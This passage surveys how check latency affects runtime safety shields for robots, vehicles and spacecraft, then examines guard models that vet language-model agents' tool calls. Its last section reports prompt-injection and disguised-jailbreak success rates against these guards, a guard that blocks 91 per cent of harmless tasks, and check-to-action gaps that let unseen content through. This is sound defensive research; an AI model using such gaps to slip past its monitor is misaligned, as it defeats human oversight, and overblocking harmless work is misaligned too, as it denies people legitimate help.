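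In simulated walking and running tasks, Wikman and colleagues' method earned the highest reward in 14 of 15 main comparisons. Three of the six competing methods had to wait for the worst-case delay before every action. When those three were also tested with shorter assumed delays, Wikman and colleagues' method was still best in 15 of 25 comparisons. These tests measured reward, so they provide no direct evidence about safety. Preparing several answers also takes computing time, which could make a slow check slower.

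### How quickly the table grows

Narasimhan and colleagues give the size of the enlarged state space as being of the order of

|S| (|Act| + 1)^τmax (τmax + 1)

where |S| is the number of original states, |Act| the number of actions and τmax the maximum delay in steps. Their car-following model has 484 states, and its reported sizes match five actions. For a maximum delay of three steps, the formula gives 484 × 6³ × 4 = 418,176 states. The real number is 75,504, because the formula also counts lists of actions whose length does not match the delay.

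The number of states still grows exponentially with the maximum delay. Each additional step multiplies it by about five, so a maximum delay of ten steps would require 5.9 billion states. Using shorter steps also increases the number of states, because the same delay then spans more steps. A delay of 300 ms is three steps of 100 ms or six steps of 50 ms, and six steps require 9.5 million states.

At three steps, the main safety calculation took 34 seconds for the car-following model. For the grid, with 1.28 million states, it took 66 minutes and produced a 49 MB shield. Because this work happens in advance, it does not slow the robot. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) uses a model-based learning method to avoid storing a growing history. However, a shield built on a learned model would inherit that model's errors.

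### Worst-case delay as a game

A designer who doesn't trust the probabilities can prepare for the worst case. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The environment always makes the most harmful move available, and the agent sees each move only after the maximum delay. The shield permits an action only if the agent can then stay safe whatever the environment does.

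In the drone's table, this permits only the entries of 100 per cent. A drone last seen at three cells that has held its position since may not advance, although advancing is 99 per cent safe. In return, the shield needs no probabilities for gusts or delays, and its guarantee holds for any nominal controller.

The shield still has to store the actions taken during the delay. To limit the resulting growth, Cano Córdoba and colleagues first solve the game without delay and then increase the delay one step at a time. If the agent cannot win from a state with a delay of one step, it cannot win with two, so the algorithm removes that state before continuing. They applied the method to a model of two cars approaching a crossing in the driving simulator CARLA. The model had about 1.1 million states, and each step lasted half a second. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one step,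 48 seconds for two and 167 seconds for three. Each extra step still multiplied the time by between three and four, but from a low starting point.

The agent avoided collisions in every CARLA scenario the team tested. In a scenario with pedestrians, the game occasionally reached a state with no permitted action, which the team attributes to rounding continuous positions and speeds to a grid. The simulation stayed safe, but a formal guarantee applies to the real system only if the grid model covers that system's behavior.

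In another test, a robot collected treasure in a grid while a child moved randomly but tended to chase the robot. With a shield that prepared for the worst case, the average number of interventions rose from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps as the delay increased from zero to three steps, and the robot's score fell from 42.5 to 26.8.

When this shield rejects an action, it must also choose a replacement without access to the current state. It lists all the states the agent could be in and picks the permitted action with the best average score over them. The score can be a state's robustness, which is the smallest number of steps from it to an unsafe state, or its controllability, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines as the longest delay under which the state still counts as safe. Both scores led to similar numbers of interventions, but robustness takes less computation.

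### Barrier certificates for a fixed delay

Some stochastic systems have too many states for a table. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Polynomial Time-Delayed Systems* (Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a function B of the recent history, with one term for the present state and one for each earlier state up to a fixed delay. The paper calls B a Krasovskii control barrier certificate, after a method from stability theory. Unlike the barrier functions in earlier sections, B is low where the system starts and high in the unsafe region.

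Suppose B is at most γ₁ for every allowed starting history and at least γ₂ in the unsafe region. If the controller keeps the expected increase of B to at most η per step, the probability of reaching the unsafe region within T steps is at most

(γ₁ + ηT)/γ₂

In one example with a delay of three steps, the rounded values are γ₁ = 0.01, γ₂ = 0.64 and η = 0.001. With these values, the risk over 40 steps is at most about 8 per cent, and the paper states a safety guarantee of 90 per cent. This upper limit on the risk rises with every step and reaches 100 per cent after 630 steps, when it no longer guarantees anything. Across three simulated systems, the guarantees ranged from 90 to 98 per cent over 20 to 60 steps.

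The conditions for finding B involve only the present state and the oldest one, so the calculation doesn't grow exponentially with the delay as a table does. However, the delay in these systems is part of the machine's own behaviour. The compressor of a jet engine, for example, reacts to its pressure and flow four steps earlier. The controller still reads the present state, and its formula combines responses to the present and old states. A wrapper with a slow check would have only the old state, a case that the paper doesn't examine.

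### When the delay model is wrong

The ε-shield's guarantee depends on accurate delay probabilities. With a safety target of 95 per cent, the search left the drone's nominal controller unchanged because the drone was already 96.2 per cent safe. If the network becomes busier and half of the observations are late, safety falls to 90.5 per cent and the shield still does not intervene. The stricter shield with ε = 0.9 would keep the drone 99.5 per cent safe, because it blocks the second advance whenever the observation is late.

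Successive delays also tend to be correlated, as Wikman and colleagues found when they recorded Wi-Fi delays in a library and an office. Narasimhan and colleagues' model can represent this correlation as long as the current delay is enough to predict the next one. It cannot distinguish a single late message from the start of a long disruption.

A lost message or an unusually slow check can exceed τmax, and the shield's table has no entry for that case. The wrapper can start the fallback as soon as the delay passes the limit, but the calculated guarantee does not cover what happens next. If the calculated guarantee is 99 per cent safety and the delay exceeds τmax in 2 per cent of tasks, the guarantee for the real system is only 97 per cent.

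### When hard scenes take longer to check

Narasimhan and colleagues also assume that the next delay depends only on the current one, not on what the robot is doing. This may be roughly true for a wireless network, but it is less plausible for safety checks, which may take longer near obstacles. Wikman and colleagues make a similar assumption for simplicity, but call delays that depend on the state "more general and realistic".

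Suppose the drone spends a fifth of its flight near the wall, where 60 per cent of its observations are late, and the rest elsewhere, where 10 per cent are late. Over the whole flight, 20 per cent are late. A designer who used only this average would expect the unshielded drone to crash in 3.8 per cent of approaches, but the actual rate is 11.4 per cent. With a target of 95 per cent safe approaches, the search would wrongly leave the controller unchanged because the estimated crash rate is below 5 per cent.

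Even a shield that responds to each delay can be wrong if checks are late more often in dangerous states, because a late verdict is then evidence of danger. Suppose a drone last seen at three cells has advanced, and is now at two cells with a probability of 90 per cent and at one cell with a probability of 10 per cent. Its position check is late 10 per cent of the time at two cells and 80 per cent of the time at one cell. By Bayes' rule, if the check is late, the probability that the drone is at one cell is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47 per cent. The probability that another advance is safe falls from 81 to 48 per cent, and the probability that holding is safe falls from 99 to 95 per cent. A shield with ε = 0.99 that ignored this evidence would permit holding, although the real probability of safety is below its threshold.

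If delays vary with the state, the designer can make the delay probabilities depend on it too, but this requires enough measurements from dangerous states, which a good controller rarely visits. A worst-case shield needs only a maximum delay that holds in the hardest scenes as well as the easy ones.

A system can also remove the dependence by holding every verdict until the maximum delay has passed, much as Schürmann and colleagues reserve a fixed computing time. The delay is then the same whatever the scene, so a shield for a fixed delay is enough. Wikman and colleagues criticise such buffering as too conservative because it delays even the quickest verdict as long as the slowest.

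## Fast rough checks and slow precise ones

The methods described so far treat the duration of a check as fixed, but designers can often choose it. With more computing time, a wrapper can calculate a tighter reachable set or find a permitted action closer to the one the agent proposed. It then interrupts the agent less often and changes its actions less. But the system keeps moving during the extra time, and the safety margin must cover that movement too.

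### The best computing time

Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at speed v, and the wrapper computes for a time c. The check overestimates how far the robot can travel by a/c, so halving the error takes twice the computing time. The constant a depends on the method and the computer (it is not an acceleration here). The margin has to cover both this error and the distance the robot travels during the check:

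margin = a/c + v · c

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at c = √(a/v), where the margin is 2√(av). If a is 0.01 m·s and v is 1 m/s, the best computing time is 0.1 s and the margin is 0.2 m. A 0.02 s check needs a margin of 0.52 m because it is rough. A 0.4 s check needs about 0.43 m because the robot moves further while it runs.

A designer does not have to find the best time exactly, because computing for half or twice as long raises the margin by only a quarter, to 0.25 m. But the best time depends on the speed, and at 4 m/s it is 0.05 s. Doubling the processor's speed halves a, which reduces the smallest margin by only 29 per cent.

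Some errors remain however much the wrapper computes. Musau and colleagues tested the reachability check for their racing car with increasing uncertainty about the parameters of the car's motion model. At 20 per cent uncertainty, the boxes that make up the reachable set covered five times the original area, and the nominal controller's share of the driving time fell from 80 to 63 per cent. In the model above, this kind of error adds a constant to the margin and leaves the best computing time unchanged. Better measurements of the car would reduce it.

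### How noise changes the best time

Suppose gusts also push the robot, with the same noise of 0.2 m/√s as for the hovering drone. By the reflection principle, with an extra margin of 2.58σ√c, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that noise uses up that margin during the check.

| Computing time | Error of the check | Drift | Margin without noise | Noise | Margin with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
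| 0.02 s | 50 cm | 2 cm | 52 cm | 7 cm | 59 cm |
| 0.05 s | 20 cm | 5 cm | 25 cm | 12 cm | 37 cm |
| 0.07 s | 14 cm | 7 cm | 21 cm | 14 cm | 35 cm |
| 0.10 s | 10 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm | 16 cm | 36 cm |
| 0.20 s | 5 cm | 20 cm | 25 cm | 23 cm | 48 cm |
| 0.40 s | 3 cm | 40 cm | 43 cm | 33 cm | 75 cm |

Noise lowers the best computing time from 0.1 s to about 0.07 s, because each extra millisecond reduces the margin by more than it would without noise. A wrapper tuned in still air would therefore compute for slightly too long in wind.

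The shift is smaller if the sensors and brakes also cause delay, because the spread grows with the square root of the total latency and so rises more slowly when the latency is already long. With another 0.1 s of delay outside the check, the best computing time is about 0.08 s, compared with 0.11 s for a drone that hovers without drifting.

### Checks that improve until the deadline

The best computing time is hard to choose in advance if the speed changes or other programs use the same processor. An anytime algorithm, such as Musau and colleagues' reachability check, avoids this choice by producing a valid answer early and improving it for as long as time allows.

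Their check looks one second ahead. The first pass divides this second into ten steps and calculates a box for each, large enough to contain every position the car can reach during that step. If enough time remains, the next pass starts again with steps half as long. This gives twice as many boxes, which fit the true reachable set more closely, and takes about twice as long.

The boxes contain the true set after every completed pass, so a verdict of "safe" from a rough pass is as reliable as one from a fine pass. Refinement helps only when a box touches an obstacle.

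A wrapper could therefore stop at the first pass that finds no collision. In the model above, suppose a rough check takes 0.02 s and passes the robot at any distance over 0.52 m. If the rough check doesn't pass the robot, the wrapper runs a precise check that takes 0.1 s. The precise check finishes after 0.12 s and needs a margin of 0.22 m, only 2 cm more than if it ran alone. In open space, the agent gets its answer five times sooner. However, the slow checks cluster near obstacles.

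Starting again for each pass also wastes time. If every pass takes twice as long as the one before, the last takes only about half of the total. If the deadline were known exactly, the check could spend the whole time on a single, finer pass. In the model, this loss doubles a and raises the smallest margin from 20 to 28 cm.

### What the anytime check achieved

Musau and colleagues timed the check on the laptop that ran their simulations and on the Jetson TX2, the small computer on the car. They allotted the check either 10 or 25 ms of each 50 ms control period and ran each setting 30 times, for a minute each time. The table shows the results at 1 m/s.

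| Computer | Budget | Mean time | Mean of the longest times in each run | Passes | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 10 ms | 6.9 ms | 11.1 ms | 4.1 | 0.27% |
| Laptop | 25 ms | 14.9 ms | 28.4 ms | 5.1 | 2.8% |
| Jetson TX2 | 10 ms | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 5.1 | 1.6% |
| Jetson TX2 | 25 ms | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 8.7 | 0.03% |

The laptop's averages are consistent with a first pass of about half a millisecond. At that rate, four passes would take 7.5 ms, five would take 15.5 ms, and six would exceed 25 ms. Making the time limit two and a half times as long therefore allowed only one more halving of the step.

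The weaker computer completed more passes in less time, which Musau and colleagues attribute to the track. A pass ends as soon as a box touches an obstacle, and their real track was only about 2 m across at its widest, so many passes ended early. The check then kept halving the step until it reached a minimum set for numerical reasons. Runtimes are a poor way to compare two computers if they check different scenes.

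The simulated tests were also easier than real ones because the simulator ran at about 0.61 times real speed. During a 25 ms check, the simulated car moved only as far as a real one would in 15 ms.

A safety check can also use computing time to look further ahead. In Musau and colleagues' wrapped runs, a longer horizon eliminated the remaining collisions, but the wrapper used the fallback much more often because the boxes grow with the horizon.

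### A smaller correction that takes five times as long

More computing time can also make the correction smaller. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents a wrapper for robot arms that takes its safety rule in words, such as "avoid the milk box". A large vision-language model first converts the camera images, the rule and the arm's position into a list of numbers. A small neural network called the critic then uses these numbers to estimate whether a proposed action will follow the rule.

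If the critic rejects the action, the wrapper can respond in two ways. Direct switching uses the action of the safe actor, a second network trained only for safety. Sampling creates 100 variations of the proposed action and draws 100 actions from the safe actor. The critic scores all of them, and the wrapper uses the acceptable one closest to the proposed action.

The arm received a new command every 50 ms. On an H100, a powerful data-centre processor, direct switching took about 43 ms, of which 42 ms went on the vision-language model. Sampling took about 220 ms, more than four times the budget. The simulator waited for the answer, so the delay had no effect on the results:

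| Task, using camera images | Direct switching (43 ms) | Sampling (220 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 44% | 46% |
| Moving a block: task completed | 46% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 66% | 72% |
| Stacking three blocks: right order | 86% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: task completed | 33% | 52% |
| Stacking four blocks: right order | 36% | 64% |

Sampling clearly helped with stacking but did not reduce collisions. The team tested each task on 50 scenes, so the differences of 2 and 6 percentage points are also too small to show that direct switching is better. Neither method was close to safe. Without a wrapper, the arm collided in 76 per cent of the block-moving scenes and 84 per cent of the wiping scenes.

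On a real robot, sampling would probably do worse. When the arm is moving a block, commands can move it up to 5 cm in each direction per control period. In 220 ms, old commands could therefore move it up to 22 cm, while the wrapper's safety margin around obstacles was 2 cm.

Even direct switching leaves only 7 ms for everything else. The nominal controller in these tests was a simple program that took less than half a millisecond, but a large robot model probably wouldn't finish in 7 ms. Tabbara and colleagues suggest using fewer samples, or training a network to output the closest safe action directly.

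### A faster filter that is also less strict

More computation does not always make a wrapper more precise. *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2026) compares two ways of steering a vehicle around obstacles. A vehicle is outside a pentagonal obstacle if it is on the outer side of at least one of the five edges. This condition makes the closest safe action difficult to find, because the permitted actions do not form a single convex region.

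The slower filter avoids the difficulty by limiting how fast the vehicle's position may worsen relative to each of the five edges. The faster one applies a condition only to the edge that the vehicle is furthest outside, which may change at the next step. For the pentagon, the faster filter therefore needs one linear inequality at each step instead of five. The second obstacle in the test had a curved outline, for which the slower filter had to solve a semidefinite programme, an optimisation over matrices that takes much longer to solve than a quadratic programme.

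On a laptop, the quadratic filter took 1.9 ms on average and at most 55 ms, while the semidefinite filter took 92 ms on average and at most 601 ms. Both kept the simulated vehicle outside the obstacles, and their paths differed by only a few centimetres on average. Paredes Salazar and colleagues point out that the filters used different solver software, so the almost 50-fold difference in average time is not due to the mathematics alone.

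The faster filter is no less precise. The paper proves that the selected-edge condition permits every action that the original condition on all edges permits, and sometimes more. The test used a modified version of the original condition, because the original can trap the vehicle beside an obstacle. In the model above, using the selected-edge condition amounts to reducing a instead of choosing another c, so a better formulation of the problem can shorten both the check and the margin.

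The simulated vehicle needed a new command every 10 ms. The semidefinite filter took about nine times that long on average. The quadratic filter met the target on average, but its slowest check took more than 50 ms. Even that check did not delay a command because the simulation advanced in fixed steps, but a real vehicle would have needed a way to handle the delay.

### Typical and longest times on a space processor

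Spacecraft computers must withstand radiation, so they are often older and slower than those on the ground. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed three kinds of wrapper for a small spacecraft that inspects another. All three used the same six barrier functions, which limit speed and keep the spacecraft from colliding or drifting away.

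The explicit wrapper solves a quadratic programme with the barrier functions at the current state. The implicit wrapper first simulates the fallback over the next 20 s and applies the barrier functions along that path. The discrete wrapper applies the barrier functions to the next state, 1 or 10 s later, which usually requires a general nonlinear solver. The table gives run times on a radiation-tolerant processor for states in the safe set and random proposed actions. The typical time is the average of the middle half of the measurements.

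| Wrapper | Typical time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.12 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Implicit, 10 s steps | 0.55 ms | 0.79 ms |
| Implicit, 1 s steps | 5.6 ms | 8.7 ms |
| Discrete, 1 s step, loose tolerance | 4.2 ms | 17 s |
| Discrete, 1 s step, tight tolerance | 9.4 ms | 48 s |
| Discrete, 10 s step, tight tolerance | 15 ms | 60 s |

The implicit wrapper took ten times as long with ten times as many steps. The version with fewer steps checks only two points on the fallback's path, so it could miss a violation between them. With a 1 s step, making the discrete wrapper's tolerance ten times as tight roughly doubled the typical time.

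The discrete wrapper's main weakness is its occasional very slow checks, which the typical times don't show. In the last row, the overall mean was 448 ms, thirty times the typical value, and the longest check ran until it reached the team's 60 s limit. In that time, the 12 kg spacecraft could travel about 150 m from rest at its full thrust of 1 N along one axis. Dunlap and colleagues think a different or better-tuned solver could greatly reduce these times.

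The check's duration also depended on the agent. With random actions, a 1 s step and the tight tolerance, the longest check took 48 s. When a trained neural network proposed the actions, the longest took 17 ms, including the network's own computing time. The checks were probably faster because the network proposed safer actions, which the solver had to correct less. With another trained network that had fewer inputs, the solver reached the 60 s limit again. Timing tests with an agent that proposes safe actions can therefore miss the overruns that occur when an agent proposes dangerous ones.

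The team also tested three commercial boards, where the explicit wrapper typically took 3 to 7 ms. These boards ran Python, while the space processor ran C++, so the difference is not due to hardware alone. On the smallest board, a typical check took 4.4 ms, but the longest took 148 ms.

### Doing the work in advance

A wrapper can be both fast and precise if most of the computing happens before the machine starts. For a backward reachable tube stored on a grid, greater precision then requires more memory instead of more computing time while the machine runs. With 100 grid points per variable and four bytes per value, a grid for three state variables takes 4 MB, but a grid for six takes 4 TB.

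A precomputed barrier function takes up much less space. The explicit wrapper for the spacecraft uses barriers that engineers worked out beforehand, which is partly why it was almost 50 times as fast as the implicit wrapper with 1 s steps.

Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, go further and solve the wrapper's optimisation problem itself in advance. They start with a set Ω from which the system can always stay within its limits. For any state x, γ is the smallest factor by which Ω can be scaled and still contain x. The barrier function is h = 1 − γ, which is 1 at the centre of Ω and 0 on its edge. In each step, h may fall by at most a fraction s of its current value. A small s makes the wrapper intervene early and gently, whereas s = 1 lets it wait until the state reaches the edge of Ω.

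They tested the method on an electric motor whose controller needs a new command every 150 microseconds (µs), too often for most optimisation software. But for a linear system with linear constraints, the wrapper's inputs fall into regions, each with a fixed linear formula for the best command. The team calculated all 127 regions in advance, so at run time the controller only had to find the right region and apply its formula. This took 14.5 to 23.7 µs on average, depending on s, and at most 28.04 µs. The maximum is a calculated limit over all 127 regions, so unlike the longest times above, it does not depend on which states were tested.

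The motor has only two state variables, and the preparation becomes harder for larger systems. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, a standard method had not found the largest possible safe set Ω after 24 hours. A rougher method found a smaller set in about one second. With this set, the wrapper took 3.4 ms on average within a control period of 100 ms. Accepting the smaller set shortened the preparation but made the wrapper more cautious.

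A neural network can replace the barrier function if the exact calculation takes too long, but this weakens the guarantee. The system is then only certain to approach a neighbourhood of Ω, whose size depends on the network's largest error. In a steering simulation, the network version was only slightly faster, taking 5.47 ms per step compared with 5.95 ms for the exact filter. Wabersich and colleagues see the network's advantage as its constant computing time, since it performs the same operations for every state.

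Model checking, which examines every state of a finite model, also moves work from runtime to design time, as in the lookup table of Narasimhan and colleagues.

Stored answers are valid only under the assumptions made at design time. The motor table applies only at 1,000 revolutions per minute, and a heavier load or worn brakes can invalidate a stored tube. Unknown obstacles are less of a problem if the wrapper stores only the robot's own reachable sets, as in reachability-based trajectory design. Changing the rule can take much longer. Tabbara and colleagues took three to five days to train one wrapper, which is a reason to train a single wrapper that accepts many rules.

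### How long a check can take

To set a deadline, a designer needs the worst-case execution time, the longest time a program can take on a given computer for any permitted input. This time could be derived for the motor because the number of regions was limited. Musau and colleagues could not derive it for their car because their software consisted of many programs that exchange messages. Like Dunlap and colleagues, they instead reported the longest time they had observed.

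An observed maximum is weak evidence about rarer delays. If 10,000 independent checks all finish on time, the true rate of overruns could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95 per cent confidence). At 20 checks per second, that would be an overrun about every three minutes. The tests also have to include the first call of each program, which can be unusually slow. On the space processor, one neural network took 0.79 ms on the first call and typically 0.025 ms afterwards.

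Limiting the solver to a fixed number of iterations gives a better bound on its running time, but the solver may stop before it finds a solution, so the wrapper still needs a response to an unfinished check. Extending the last approved command by default is not safe, because the check that approved it covered only a limited time.

### Continuing with the last certified plan

If a check overruns, the wrapper can follow its last certified plan to a safe end, as Schürmann and colleagues' controller does.

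Suppose the wrapper approves half a second of driving at 20 m/s, followed by braking at 8 m/s² for 2.5 s. If the next verdict arrives within that half second, the car continues under a new plan; otherwise it starts to brake. A longer driving phase allows longer overruns, but every extra 0.1 s requires another 2 m of free road.

The plan must be stored where another program or a simple controller can use it to apply the brakes without the late computer. Other road users also have to behave as the check assumed. Musau and colleagues' check assumes that opponents keep their speed and direction for one second, so its approval no longer holds if one of them swerves within that second.

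### Using an unfinished optimisation

A wrapper that looks for the safe action closest to the agent's proposal may have found a safe action, though not the closest, when time runs out. For the first section's car, coasting 35 m from the wall, the closest permitted acceleration is −4 m/s². If the solver stops at −5 m/s², the car brakes harder than necessary but stays safe. If it stops at −3 m/s², the command is closer to the agent's proposal but violates the barrier condition.

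If a solver is stopped early, its intermediate result is safe to use only if it satisfies every constraint. Some solvers move from one permitted action to a better one at each step, so the designer can stop them at any time after they find the first. Others approach the solution from outside the permitted region, and their results may be unsafe until they finish. With either kind, the wrapper can check the last result before using it by substituting it into the constraints, which takes far less time than solving the problem.

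Sampling can stop early, because any candidate that passes the critic's check is usable and further candidates only reduce the correction. In Tabbara and colleagues' wrapper, direct switching took 43 ms, and sampling 200 candidates added about 177 ms. If each candidate takes equally long, the 7 ms left in the control period after direct switching would be enough for about eight. If none of them passes, the wrapper can use the safe actor's action, which it has already calculated. However, the critic is a trained network without a guarantee, so it only estimates whether a candidate is safe.

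### Switching to the fallback

If there is neither a certified plan nor an acceptable intermediate result, the wrapper must start the fallback. A timer can trigger it without waiting for the check, but the timer must expire while the system is still in the recoverable set. If a car has 250 ms to spare and its brakes take 40 ms to build up force, the timer must expire within 210 ms of the measurement.

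The fallback also needs its own processor or guaranteed priority, because whatever delays the check may delay the fallback too, as in the drone crashes that Desai and colleagues saw in simulation.

On Musau and colleagues' laptop, the check missed its 25 ms budget 2.8 per cent of the time, or about once every 1.8 s. Their wrapper returns control only after 1.5 s of safe proposals, so switching at every missed deadline would leave the fallback in control for about 46 per cent of the time. With the 10 ms budget, the fallback would be in control for about 7 per cent of the time. Alternatively, the wrapper could treat 25 ms as a target and start the fallback only if the check has not finished in time for the next command.

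Finally, the fallback has to be safe. Musau and colleagues did not verify theirs. It was a cautious version of one of their nominal controllers that drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped within 0.5 m of an obstacle. The wrapper reduced collisions in most settings where they occurred. But with two cars on the track and the nominal version of the same controller driving at 0.5 m/s, every run with the wrapper ended in a collision, and no run without it did. This may be because a car that slows down or stops on a race track becomes an obstacle for the car behind.

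## Language-model agents whose checks take seconds

Many of the wrappers described so far need only milliseconds for a typical check, because engineers have already described the danger in equations. No equation describes which emails, payments or file changes would do harm. Wrappers for language-model agents therefore often use a guard model, a second language model that reads a proposed action and judges whether it is safe. The guard model's check can take several seconds, during which other people and programs can change the files, pages and accounts the action concerns.

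### How a guard model checks a tool call

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are short structured commands such as "send this text to this address". A program executes each call and returns the result, which the agent uses to choose its next call. The wrapper holds each call until the guard model gives a verdict.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a guard model. It receives the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, all earlier calls with their results, and the proposed call. It outputs whether the call is safe and, separately, whether the context contains a source of risk, such as instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page. A call can be safe even after the agent has read hidden instructions, as long as the agent ignores them.

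A language model generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses nearly all its parameters for each one. StepGuard has four billion parameters, so each token takes roughly eight billion arithmetic operations. An average check produces 195.5 tokens and takes 0.6 s. That is about 5,000 times as long as the explicit wrapper for the inspection spacecraft, which typically took 0.12 ms on a much slower processor.

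Output length can affect a guard model's latency more than model size does. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) compared its four-billion-parameter guard model of the same name with the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on the same type of processor. Llama Guard 3 generated 3 tokens per check and took 0.15 s, while Safety Sentry generated 78 and took 1.57 s. The extra tokens explain the verdict and, if necessary, contain a question for the user. Safety Sentry generates its verdict first, so a wrapper could release an approved call before the explanation is complete.

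### What the measurements count

The published figures for guard models measure different things. Zheng and colleagues timed StepGuard on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. StepGuard ran 4.22 checks per task, which added 2.53 s, or 7.24 per cent of the total task time. Chen and colleagues timed 277 steps from 50 test cases. Their agent took 3.75 s per step on its own, and Safety Sentry added 1.57 s.

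Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, timed a complete planning step. Their wrapper, TRIAD, can approve a call, refuse the task or send the agent an explanation of what is wrong with its plan. In the last case, the agent writes a new plan and the guard model checks that one too, with at most three attempts per step. The mean step time rose from 1.88 to 6.98 s, and the longest step took 27.54 s.

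| Wrapper | Unit | Time without the guard | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | Task | about 32.4 s | 2.53 s | 8% |
| Safety Sentry | Step | 3.75 s | 1.57 s | 42% |
| TRIAD | Step, including revisions | 1.88 s | 5.10 s | 271% |

The percentages depend on the agent's speed as well as the guard's. In the StepGuard test, everything except the guard took about 7.7 s per check, twice as long as an agent step in the Safety Sentry test. With that slower agent, Safety Sentry would have added about 20 per cent instead of 42. The two guard models are the same size, but StepGuard produced two and a half times as many tokens in less than half the time, so the hardware probably differed too.

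The time per check can also be misleading, because a guard's verdicts affect how many steps the agent takes. In the StepGuard test, a check with another guard model, ShieldAgent-THU, took 0.90 s, 1.5 times as long as with StepGuard. The agent also made more calls with ShieldAgent-THU, 5.86 per task, so the added time per task was 5.25 s, about twice as much as with StepGuard.

Most of TRIAD's added time probably comes from the guard model, which writes a five-part analysis before each verdict. Only 16 per cent of the checks in Sun and colleagues' tests led to a revision, and 93 per cent of those needed just one more round. Even the smallest increase for any step was 2.23 s.

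Intervention latency is longer than any of these added times because it also includes the time the agent spends planning after it receives its latest information. When Safety Sentry approves a call, that information is on average about 5.3 s old (3.75 s of planning and 1.57 s of checking). If Safety Sentry asks the user for permission instead, the information keeps ageing until the user answers. The 1.57 s excludes this wait, which could last minutes or hours.

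### Whether the slower guards were safer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six guards on a simulated household robot. The robot received 300 harmful instructions, disguised in five ways, and 300 harmless ones. The table shows how often the harm happened in the simulation. The times cover only the guard's computing during a harmless task.

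| Guard | How it decides | Guard time per task | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, text only | One fine-tuned model | 0.12–0.60 s | 19.6–21.2% |
| The same two, text and camera image | One fine-tuned model | 0.12–0.60 s | 28.6–34.1% |
| RoboGuard | A language model adapts formal rules to each scene | 7.59 s | 23.9% |
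| MADRA | Several language models debate | 9.72 s | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every action | 22.81 s | 5.8% |

The two slowest guards prevented the most harm, but RoboGuard did worse than text-only models that took less than a tenth of its time. Adding the camera image made the fast models less safe. The team suggests this is because most of what the camera captures is harmless, which pushes the model towards a verdict of "safe".

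RoboSafe cut the harm to 5.8 per cent, but it intervened in 93 per cent of the harmful tasks and also blocked 91 per cent of the harmless ones. A guard that blocked 91 per cent of all instructions at random would have cut the harm to about 4.3 per cent. In this test, RoboSafe therefore barely distinguished dangerous instructions from harmless ones, despite 22.81 s of reasoning. The text-only Llama Guard, checking instructions before the robot started planning, stopped 60 per cent of the harmful tasks and only 2.7 per cent of the harmless ones.

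The StepGuard tests support the same conclusion. On AgentDojo, attacks through hidden instructions succeeded in 25.1 per cent of cases without a guard, 1.2 per cent with StepGuard, 6.2 per cent with TS-Guard and 18.1 per cent with ShieldAgent-THU. TS-Guard and ShieldAgent-THU took about 50 per cent longer per check than StepGuard, so training seems to have mattered more than computing time.

A longer check can help an agent complete its tasks even when it doesn't make the agent safer. Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD on one agent with hidden instructions in tool results. Without a guard, the agent completed only 1.6 per cent of its original tasks. When they put TS-Guard into their framework, attacks succeeded in 4.2 per cent of cases and the agent completed 0.6 per cent of the tasks. With their own guard model, which they had trained to suggest revisions, attacks succeeded in 6.1 per cent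 of cases and the agent completed 61.6 per cent of the tasks. As with the control filters that search for a smaller correction, the longer procedure mainly made the wrapper less disruptive.

Total task time is a poor measure of a guard's speed, because a blocked task ends early. With the text-only EMBGuard checking the instruction first, the average harmless task took 0.96 times as long as without a guard. The guard's own running time isn't enough either, because it doesn't show when the guard intervenes. AgentSpec's rules take practically no time, but they apply to single actions, and AgentSpec typically stopped a harmful task only after the robot had run for between half and slightly more than the full duration of an unguarded task. The text-only Llama Guard stopped tasks after 2 to 6 per cent of that duration. But an early check also goes out of date sooner, since an approval given before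 the robot plans anything is already several steps old when the last action begins.

### What can change between the check and the action

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a client a report from a shared folder. The agent reads the report and proposes an email, which a guard model checks. During the check, a colleague adds confidential salary figures to the file. The guard model then approves the email. If the tool call attaches the file by name, the client receives figures that neither the agent nor the guard model has read. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it.

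The wrapper can avoid this mistake by saving a copy of the approved report and sending only that copy. But the copy can be out of date. If the colleague had instead corrected a wrong price, the client would receive the old price.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) counted the ordinary tasks in which an early tool call reads something that a later call assumes has not changed. They took the 97 tasks in AgentDojo and removed those with only one tool call and those designed to test hidden instructions, which left 66. Of these, 56 (85 per cent) fit the description. A change between the two calls could cause an error in these tasks, but the percentage does not measure how often such changes happen.

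They also measured the gap between the two calls, which averaged 1.77 s. Their agent had no guard model. Adding StepGuard's 0.6 s check before the second call would lengthen the gap by a third, and adding TRIAD's, which averages 5.1 s, would make it almost four times as long. The 2026 guard studies report how long checks take but not how often anything changed during a check.

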